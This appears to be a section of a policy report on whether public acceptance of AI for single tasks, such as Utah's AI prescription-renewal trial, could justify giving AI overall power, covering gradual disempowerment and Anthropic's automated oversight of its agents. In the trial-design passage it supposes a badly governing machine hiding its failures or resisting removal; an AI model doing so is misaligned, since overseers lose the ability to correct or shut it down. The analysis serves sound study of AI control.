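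Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while a human keeps oversight or the final say. Participants' descriptions only partly support this. Of the people who wanted at least some automation and described how it should work, two-thirds asked for help or collaboration and almost half asked the AI to carry out the task. Only 8.8 percent of the descriptions explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. People may take that right for granted, or may not think of it until something goes wrong.

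An earlier survey found even less support for full automation. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. Respondents could choose no AI, a human lead with AI help, an AI lead with human help, or full automation. They most often wanted a human to lead, and full automation was not the average preference for any task. Individuals disagreed widely, especially about cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

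The figures for acceptance in 2019 (zero) and 2026 (15 percent) can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Lubars and Tan had about five answers per task in each version of their survey, and they counted a task as one for full automation only if its average was at least 3.5 out of 4. At least three of the five people had to choose full automation, and the others had to come close. None of Wheeler and colleagues' nine areas would pass a similar test, since even travel averaged only 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The 2019 survey also didn't ask people to assume that the AI could do the task. Public attitudes may well have shifted as the machines improved, but these surveys can't show by how much.

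Both surveys mostly concern tasks that people would otherwise do for themselves. Letting an AI book a flight saves a traveller a chore, but a travel agent loses their income when their employer gives that work to an AI.

### Whether acceptance shows that a replacement is right

A firm can get customers to accept a machine without improving it, for instance by making them wait much longer for a person. Human involvement can also win goodwill without improving performance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues, which found that rejected applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager had reviewed the AI's decision. The studies didn't establish that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate. A manager who approved every decision without checking it might produce much of the same effect, at least while applicants didn't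 know.

People can also underestimate or overestimate a machine. The recruiters in the Philippines underestimated the AI even though many had worked with it. Drivers who overrate their own skill demand more of a driverless car than its record can justify. Customers, by contrast, can be satisfied with a machine because they never notice its errors.

The objections of people who would lose income to a machine deserve weight despite their obvious motive, because lost income is a real cost. A count of opinions can hide that cost. If replacing 1,000 workers costs each of them $10,000 and saves a million customers $5 each, the workers lose $10 million and the customers gain only $5 million. Yet if everyone votes for their own interest, the replacement wins by 1,000 to 1. Friis and Riley's majorities have this weakness, because almost everyone who rated cashiers had some other job. The workers'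 opposition would be better evidence of harm than the public's approval is of benefit.

Acceptance is most informative when the person accepting a machine is affected by its errors, can see them and can easily switch to a human. Someone who keeps using an AI to plan holidays is probably right that it suits them. The same person's approval of software that screens other people for benefits is much less informative, since they will never experience its mistakes.

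People who must live under a public decision have some claim to reject the way it is made, even for bad reasons, and a government that overrides them may lose the cooperation it needs. Their refusal can justify keeping a human on the task without evidence that the human does it better.

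## Why handing over one task differs from handing over overall power

Profit and public acceptance are sometimes reason enough to give a machine a single task, but only because safeguards that people tend to take for granted are in place. This doesn't show that they could ever justify giving a machine *overall power*, the authority to set goals, allocate resources and make rules across a whole society. The safeguards are easy to see in a Utah trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions, because the state had to write most of them down.

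### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. The office signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, and announced the trial in January 2026. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

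Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the medicine's label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed medicines. The patient then answers questions about whether the medicine is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for a human, the case goes to a physician. The system may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

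The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant.

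Physicians check the system's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The machine only assists until the second phase, when it takes over the task. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months.

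Patients pay $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, two minutes of review uses up the $4. So the price probably makes commercial sense only if physicians eventually stop checking most renewals.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages from the state's data, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

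| | Requests |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 720 |
| – the physician agreed | 655 |
| – the physician wanted more information | 65 |
| The system passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| – the physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare also reports a 97 percent figure, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. But the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the score. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83 percent of all the recommended renewals.

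State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the system makes this decision about as well as a physician does, given the same information. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged most cases from what the system had gathered. Their agreement also doesn't show whether patients stayed healthy.

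The trial is too small to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously injured someone, there would be a 78 percent chance that 250 patients could each have one renewal without any serious injury. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system.

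The office argues in its memo that critics compare the system with an ideal doctor. In practice, a clinician covering for a colleague often approves a queue of renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can sometimes supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office also cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without the system, some of them may stop taking their medicine. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, because a patient's kidneys or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit.

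### The licensing board's protest

In a letter of April 20 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and called for the state to suspend the trial immediately. The signers argued that a refill is a chance to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for years. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups on other problems. On this view, even a system that renewed prescriptions perfectly could leave patients without the reassessment that used to come with a renewal.

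Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board unanimously ratified its letter in May, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

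The criticism had some effect. Doctronic's terms of service had denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. It also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list and adding questions and physician visits for patients on blood thinners. It commissioned an independent review and set up a working group with the board.

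By November 4 the state had kept the Doctronic trial going but dropped two drugs from it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The original 12 months ended in late October, and the agreement allows only one extension, of up to a year. The state has also approved a similar renewal service from August AI, with outside evaluators from the start, and a service from Nolla Health whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla met the board before approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. In January, "no new prescriptions" was one of the limits that made the Doctronic trial look safe. The state relaxed that limit for another company only nine months later, though acne creams carry little risk.

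### Testing the safeguards against overall power

People set the goal for Doctronic's system. Doctors choose the treatment, and the system decides only whether the patient can safely continue it. A machine with overall power would choose among goals. If one policy would raise average income by 10 percent and another would add three years to the lives of the poorest tenth of the population, the machine would decide how much weight each result gets. People could write their own weights into it at the start, but the authority to make rules for a society includes the authority to revise them. The machine would also have to interpret any instructions in situations nobody had foreseen.

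Outsiders can measure the results in Utah. The state receives monthly reports, independent reviewers can check them, and physicians with no stake in Doctronic can complain in public. Outsiders can also compare thousands of prescription renewals with what doctors would have done. Nobody can make that comparison for a government, because it would take many copies of the same country, some run by humans and some by a machine. A machine that governed a country would also control the budgets of the statisticians, courts and universities that might assess it.

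Handing over overall power leaves nobody independent to decide whether the machine governs better. People who depend on the machine for their budgets and information aren't independent. If the people judging it can examine it freely and overrule it, they hold the final authority, and the machine doesn't have overall power.

The possible harm in Utah is small compared with the harm a society's ruler can do. A wrong renewal affects one patient and lasts at most 90 days unless someone renews it again, although a software fault could affect many patients at once. A ruler decides on wars, policing and food supplies, where one error can kill millions of people, and no later correction can undo those deaths.

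Patients in Utah can also go elsewhere. They have to choose Doctronic's service and consent to it, and they can ask for a physician at any stage. Their use of the service is therefore some evidence that it suits them, and Doctronic loses income if they stop. Citizens can leave a badly governed country only if another will take them, and they would have nowhere to go if the same system governed everywhere. A ruler can also raise money through taxes, so a surplus would not show that anyone valued its rule.

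Under the Utah agreement, injured patients keep their legal rights, so someone has to pay for mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. Liability works because a court can take money from a company that doesn't want to lose it. A machine that made the law could change the rules of liability, and it isn't clear what a court could take from the machine.

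Finally, Utah can withdraw its permission, because either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. *Revocability* also requires that people can manage without the machine, and they can, because doctors still renew prescriptions every day. That could change. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest hospital groups, expects up to 40 percent of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035 and describes AI as a bridge to a new model. If clinics stopped keeping enough staff to handle renewals, the state would still have the legal right to cancel but would hesitate to use it. A society that had stopped governing itself would be in a much worse position, especially if the machine also commanded the police and the army.

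Most of these objections apply to a human dictator too, which is why constitutions divide power and limit terms of office. Existing governments also do badly on some of these points. They publish misleading statistics, and courts rarely hold ministers responsible for bad decisions. So someone could accept all the objections and still think a machine would be better than the current system.

### The case for better rulers

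The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) seems to allow competent machines to have authority over people. According to his *normal justification thesis*, a party normally has legitimate authority over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A patient who wants to avoid dangerous drug combinations has a reason to follow a good pharmacist's instructions. If a machine gives better instructions, the thesis applies to it in the same way.

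But Raz's test grants authority over one subject at a time. He observes that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, though they might still be bound by its rules on other subjects. Likewise, a machine that was right about drug interactions would gain no authority over taxes or schools. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, even if a machine could pick a better spouse for someone than they would pick themselves, that wouldn't give it the right to make the choice.

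Under Raz's theory, a machine could still gain something like overall power by passing the test in one field after another. Richard Arneson's theory could justify handing over overall power more directly. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, because a vote is power over other people's lives, and whoever has such power must justify it by its results for the people it affects. Arneson thinks democracy usually meets this standard better than the alternatives do, but his theory would favour another system that reliably produced more just results.

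This argument applies the rule from the start of the report to government, with the same moral force. Suppose human ministers run a health system in which 10,000 people a year die of treatable illness, and a machine would cut that to 2,000. Voters who keep the ministers because they like having a say are accepting 8,000 more deaths a year, and many of those who die would presumably have given up their say in order to live. Anyone who thinks patients should get the more accurate diagnosis needs a reason why they shouldn't also get the government that would keep more of them alive.

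One reason is that applying Arneson's argument requires knowing which system produces better results. In the example, comparing the number of deaths is enough, but only because there is one agreed measure and a reliable forecast. A real government has to weigh deaths against liberty, income and much else, and running a trial to get a reliable forecast would itself require handing over power. The instrumental case for machine rule holds if machines would produce better results, but nobody is in a position to establish that they would.

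### Expertise and the right to rule

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects even to rulers who do know best. Someone who infers authority from expertise commits what he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. An accountant may know how a client should spend money, but the client doesn't have to obey. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave extra votes to the educated, for example, others could reasonably suspect that educated people share some unidentified bias.

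The suspicion is easier to justify with machines. Similar companies train them on similar data, so they could share a bias that escapes every test other machines helped to design. A government could not dismiss the suspicion by pointing to a machine's excellent results at separate tasks, because those results would not show what it would do with authority over all of them.

Arneson's side can reply that Estlund's requirement lets mistaken people veto policies that would save lives. That is a serious drawback, and the requirement is hard to apply because someone has to decide which objections are reasonable. It would also permit machine rule if all reasonable people came to accept it, so the objection is weaker than a permanent ban. But it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to give the machine power, which seems right when a mistake might be impossible to undo.

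In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applies Estlund's concern to government by algorithm, which Danaher calls *algocracy*. He thinks legitimate decisions require procedures that people can understand and take part in, as well as good results. If an algorithm reaches a good decision by reasoning that nobody can follow, those who disagree have nothing to argue against. Danaher considers several remedies, including human review, but doubts they will be enough, because reviewers may not understand the reasoning either.

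Danaher's worry also applies to Doctronic, since few patients could check how it weighs a drug interaction. It matters less there because a pharmacist can check, and because patients broadly agree on what they want from the system. People disagree about what they want from a government, and they settle those disagreements partly by having the chance to argue. This argument for human decisions is stronger than the one about individual hearings, because it concerns who makes the rules as well as who applies them.

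### What governments and companies have done

Albania appears to have gone furthest toward handing power to a machine, but mostly in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised it would rid government contracts of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians obtain official documents. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human politician still answers for it and can switch it off. Evaluating bids under rules written by people is a task, or a group of tasks, and involves far less power than setting a government's goals.

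Even for that task, using a machine doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concern the officials, not the software's decisions, but they show why it is misleading to call a machine incorruptible. Whoever writes its criteria or controls its data can still favour a bidder.

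In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company says it expects to let AI systems act more independently as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people can't take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid it for now. The distinction is sound, and it's notable that a company with so much to gain from selling capable AI draws it. But the document does not bind governments or competitors.

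Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would stop handing over control much earlier. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and they oppose agents that can write and run their own code without human limits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports independent checks more than a ban on autonomy. Doctronic's system could be safe enough even if nobody watched each prescription renewal, provided someone outside could find its errors and stop it.

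Acemoglu prefers AI that advises people over AI that acts as their agent. This distinction is useful for political power, since a president who hears a machine's advice can also hear from its critics. The distinction weakens in practice if the president always follows the machine's recommendations, as an official who signs 96 rulings a day might.

Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) that he wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. He also thinks that many of the right principles are already known and the world mainly lacks institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. The dispute in Utah supports this view, because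 everyone there agreed that the system should be safe but argued about who had the right to check.

### Handing over power in part or on trial

A country could give a machine one power at a time, for a fixed period, and extend the machine's authority only if the results were good, much as Utah does with prescriptions.

Governments already delegate some of their power to people, and this can work. A parliament may set a target for inflation and leave the interest rate to a central bank, whose governor it can replace. If a machine set the interest rate on the same terms, people would still choose the goal, economists could still measure inflation, and the parliament could still take the power back. A bad decision could do much more harm than in Utah, so the evidence would have to be stronger, but it would be the same kind of evidence. The machine would not have overall power, because it could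 not change its own target. Many such delegations might gradually leave people with little influence, a hypothesis called *gradual disempowerment*, but that is a separate question.

A trial of overall power is harder to design than a trial of one task. Utah's later phases will face one of the difficulties, because physicians will review only a sample of renewals. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warns that human review then becomes occasional instead of continuous. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten dangerous errors, a 5 percent sample would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent sample about 35 percent. Patients and pharmacists would report some of the errors the sample missed. But a government's worst decisions may take decades to cause harm, so a short trial could end before there was anything to report.

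The larger difficulty is ending the trial. Suppose a machine has a 90 percent chance of governing slightly better than people do, a gain of 1 unit a year, and a 10 percent chance of governing terribly, a loss of 20 units a year. The table shows the expected result over 50 years if people try to remove a bad machine after two years.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can never remove it | 45 | 100 | −55 |
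| People can always remove it | 45 | 4 | +41 |
| People can always remove a good machine, but a bad one only half the time | 45 | 52 | −7 |

The machine is equally good in all three cases, so whether it is worth trying depends entirely on whether people could remove it if it governed badly. In the last case, the trial would be a mistake even though people could remove the machine 95 percent of the time overall. A machine that governs badly is the kind most likely to hide its failures or resist removal, so testing the off switch on one that is behaving well reveals little about whether people could remove a bad one.

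People could improve the odds by keeping the army, the courts and the sources of information out of the machine's control, and by keeping enough trained officials to take over. A trial on those terms might be worth running. It would test how well a machine governs under human supervision. Good results would support continuing that supervision, because nobody would have seen how the machine behaved without it.

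## Whether many single replacements add up to a transfer of power

Citizens can refuse to give a machine overall power only if somebody proposes it. They might instead lose their influence through thousands of smaller decisions, none of them presented as a transfer of power. A firm automates its accounts because the software makes fewer errors, a ministry automates its letters to save money, and a voter asks a chatbot to explain a referendum because it answers at once. Nobody tests the combined effect of these replacements, though each may pass a sensible test of its own.

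The hypothesis that many single replacements add up to a transfer of power is called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their economies, governments and culture even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its users asked, and that this could even end in human extinction. Choices that make sense individually can have bad combined results, as when competing firms automate past the point that maximises their joint profit. The dispute is over whether people can lose power in the same way.

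### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions serve people fairly well. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Workers spend their wages on things they want, so firms do well by making those things. When machines do the work, less of the money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Competition pushes firms to automate decisions as well as labour, because a company whose managers approve every purchase is slower than a competitor whose software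 buys parts on its own. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes firms depend on the machines sooner.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer, but their share of all spending shrinks, and so does their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

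Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and the police. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its people, and one whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason not to provoke the crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. The closest existing case is the *rentier state*, which is funded by a source such as oil, needs little tax and tends to be less accountable to the public.

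The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so a harmful idea might keep spreading because machines pass it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small, and one chatbot persona is weak evidence that machines could take over how a culture evolves. It is more plausible that people who get their news, advice and company from AI systems will pay less attention to one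 another.

People who lose influence in one of these areas might hope to recover it through another, for example by electing a government that taxes machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also use their profits from automation to influence politics and public opinion. They can lobby for looser rules and promote automation to the public, much as the tobacco industry did for cigarettes. Looser rules speed up automation, which gives the companies more money and workers less. If voters also get their political information from the companies' products, they will find it harder to see what is happening.

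### A minister who still signs

Suppose officials at a transport ministry brief the minister on a problem, draft a rule, estimate its cost and review the result before the minister signs it. Over four years, the ministry hands the officials' four tasks to an AI system, one at a time.

| Year | Step the system takes over | Test it passes | Steps officials still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Briefing | Briefs leave out fewer relevant facts | Drafting, costing, review |
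| 2 | Drafting | Courts strike down fewer rules | Costing, review |
| 3 | Costing | Estimates are off by 6 percent instead of 10 | Review |
| 4 | Review | It finds more of the errors that testers planted | None |

For the first three years, officials can still catch what the system misses. After the fourth year, only the minister sees a rule before it takes effect, and no test has covered that arrangement. Suppose a brief overlooks a rule's effect on bus passengers, and each of the three later teams has an independent 40 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one team notices is about 78 percent. If one model does all four steps and ignores bus passengers at every step, only the minister can catch the omission.

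The minister has as much legal power as before, but hears about the problem from the system, chooses between options it drafted and knows only the costs it calculated. The minister can refuse to sign, but nobody is left to write an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of government, in which politicians officially decide but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

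But ministers have always depended on officials who know more than they do and have interests of their own. A minister with a good AI system can get ten alternatives in a morning, which may give an elected politician more control over policy than a slow or hostile department ever did. A lot depends on whether the minister can check the system against an independent source. A small team of officials who estimate the cost of some rules without the system might be enough, or a rival system overseen by parliament. But if the team were judged only on its estimates, it would look slower and less accurate than the machine, so it would be an obvious target for the next round of savings.

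### Conflict and resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the most thorough criticism. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly react to losing their jobs and their say in government. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse, but he thinks they leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

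Jedlička can point to many examples of people resisting machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have tried hunger strikes and feeding bad data to the models. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better than the Luddites at organising. Jedlička also expects AI's course to differ between countries, which makes a single worldwide transfer of power less likely. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, while the Communist Party keeps tight control of AI in China.

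Jedlička's most original point is that resistance to the machines may begin before they arrive. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A belief that AI is about to take power could instead lead people to prevent it. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough in AI become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

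The cases from earlier sections give him some support. Staff at Commonwealth Bank got job cuts reversed, Illinois banned AI therapy, and California barred Waymo from its freeways. His complaint that Kulveit and colleagues ignore such checks is not quite right. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms, but expect competition to gradually weaken them all. His complaint about conflict is fairer. They deal with revolt mainly by supposing that AI-equipped police could prevent it, which assumes that governments get such police before people rebel.

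The disagreement is about whether resistance still works once nobody needs the people resisting. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Commonwealth Bank still needed its staff, and the union would have had much less leverage if the bot had worked. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect. On this reasoning, people have the most leverage early, when each replacement looks harmless and they have little reason to use it. Anticipation is the best answer to that problem, because people who fear a later loss can act while employers and governments still need them.

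Differences between countries may also help less than Jedlička hopes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. If a cautious country grows by 2 percent a year and an equally large rival by 6 percent, the rival's economy is more than twice as big after 20 years. The cautious country might accept that gap if its rival left it alone.

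Jedlička acknowledges that he does not offer a predictive model, that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could entrench whoever was in charge. His argument gives good reason to expect conflict, but much less reason to expect people to win it.

### Ownership, votes and law

People might also keep their influence without working. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and shareholders direct companies they have never visited. Even in Restrepo's model of an economy where machines can do all the valuable work, total wages hold up. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could stay prosperous through ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but doubt that prosperity would preserve their influence.

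Suppose the poorer 90 percent of a country's people earn 70 percent of its wages and own 10 percent of its capital. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, this group receives 46 percent of that income. Automation then makes the economy five times larger but cuts wages to 6 percent of national income. The group's share falls to 13.6 percent. Its average income rises 48 percent, but its members now decide how to spend less than a seventh of the country's income instead of nearly half.

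A government could restore the old share by taxing the owners and paying this group another 32 percent of national income. About 70 percent of the group's income would then come from the state. The government would be supporting people whose taxes it used to depend on. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, just when the state has less need to please its citizens.

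Giving people shares in the machines would avoid a yearly argument over payments. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution very rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old assets did not give them control of the new ones. A public fund could largely avoid that mistake by buying into new companies as they appeared, but like any owner, it would still need courts and police to enforce its claims.

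Votes have the same weakness, since they count only if officials obey the result. Nobody knows whether rules can outlast the dependence that helped to produce them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which is encouraging. But it still needs its people to run and defend the country, so it shows only that a democracy can survive large revenues that do not come from taxing its citizens' work. Pensioners are a weak precedent too, because governments that court them also need their working children. If ownership and legal protection can preserve influence, people would be wise to secure them while their labour still gives them bargaining power.

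### Inside Anthropic

AI companies have gone further than most in replacing their own staff's work, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, the company said Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, and they can hardly read 45 times as much code as carefully as they once read their own.

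A count of code says little about who decides what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closer by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and placed the work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. The results for August work out as follows:

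| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | about two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | none |

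The share of work that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent in March, so the rise took about half a year by either account. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers a year earlier, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The index is a prototype, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the change.

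Humans still choose the goals and approve the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This division of decisions is changing, though. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research as well as a human researcher. Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

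Anthropic most resembles the imaginary ministry in how it supervises its AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it happened and blocked roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, the ones that the software ranks as most urgent. This is a sensible use of their time, but they will probably not see a danger that the software fails to recognise.

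METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from August to October. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It also estimates that about 80 percent of the speedup comes from AI. Most of that comes from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

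Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others speed up too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on one evaluator's judgment.

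Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is a good defence against gradual change because it forces somebody to stop and decide, but it works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

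The events reported alongside these measurements give both sides some support. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes an employee who resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and several heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace. Jedlička predicts this kind of reaction to an expected danger. Yet President Trump rejected new rules, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this from competing companies.

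None of this shows that people at Anthropic have lost power. Someone who directs a hundred agents may have far more influence than someone who writes code by hand, so for now automation may be concentrating power in fewer people instead of moving it to machines. If so, people outside the company could still lose power.

### What would favour each side

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These measures are worth knowing, but they would not settle the disagreement, because Jedlička could accept that all three will rise for years. Protests would not settle it either, because both sides expect some. A better test would be whether outcomes still change when people change their minds.

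One such test is whether the ministry's rules change as much after a new party wins an election as they did after past elections. If they do, voters still have influence, no matter how much of the drafting is done by machines. If the rules stay much the same when governments change, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right. It would also support their view if spending on schools fell as labour's share of income fell, since their theory implies that states educate people partly because they need workers.

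The strongest support for Jedlička's view would come from limits that held even though they were expensive. For example, a country might keep people in charge of some kind of work for a decade after machines could do it more cheaply, while its competitors did not. Strikes would also support his view if workers won them in jobs that machines could already do well. A victory like the one at Commonwealth Bank fits both theories, because the machine there did not do the job well enough.

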